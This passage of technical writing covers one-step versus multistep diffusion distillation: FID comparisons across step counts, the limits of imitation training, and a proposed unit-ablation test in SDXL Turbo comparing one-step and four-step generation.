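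Zheng and Yang also give a reason to expect differences. They trained generators with 2 to 10 steps the same way as the one-step model. Measured by FID, all matched the real images about equally well, but the more steps a generator took, the further its images were from the one-step model's. Zheng and Yang argue that generators with different numbers of steps arrive at different solutions. However, FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular seed gives a different picture. When the researchers froze the same layers but trained the student to imitate the diffusion model's outputs, it performed poorly. Imitation therefore seems to require larger changes to the convolutional units than GAN training does.

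Their images were at most 64×64 pixels and had no text prompts. Extra steps still tend to help with larger images generated from prompts. *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) trains a one-step student and then extends it one step at a time, because each added step improves quality. Surkov and colleagues likewise trained their autoencoders on one-step images but used four steps for RIEBench.

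A researcher can run SDXL Turbo in one step or four, and so can measure what the one-step setting leaves out. The researcher ablates the unit in one-step generation, then at every step of a four-step run with the same prompts and starting noise. If the effects on the concept agree, the one-step result is a reasonable guide to what that unit does. If they differ, the 26-pass test of all step combinations can show which steps are responsible.
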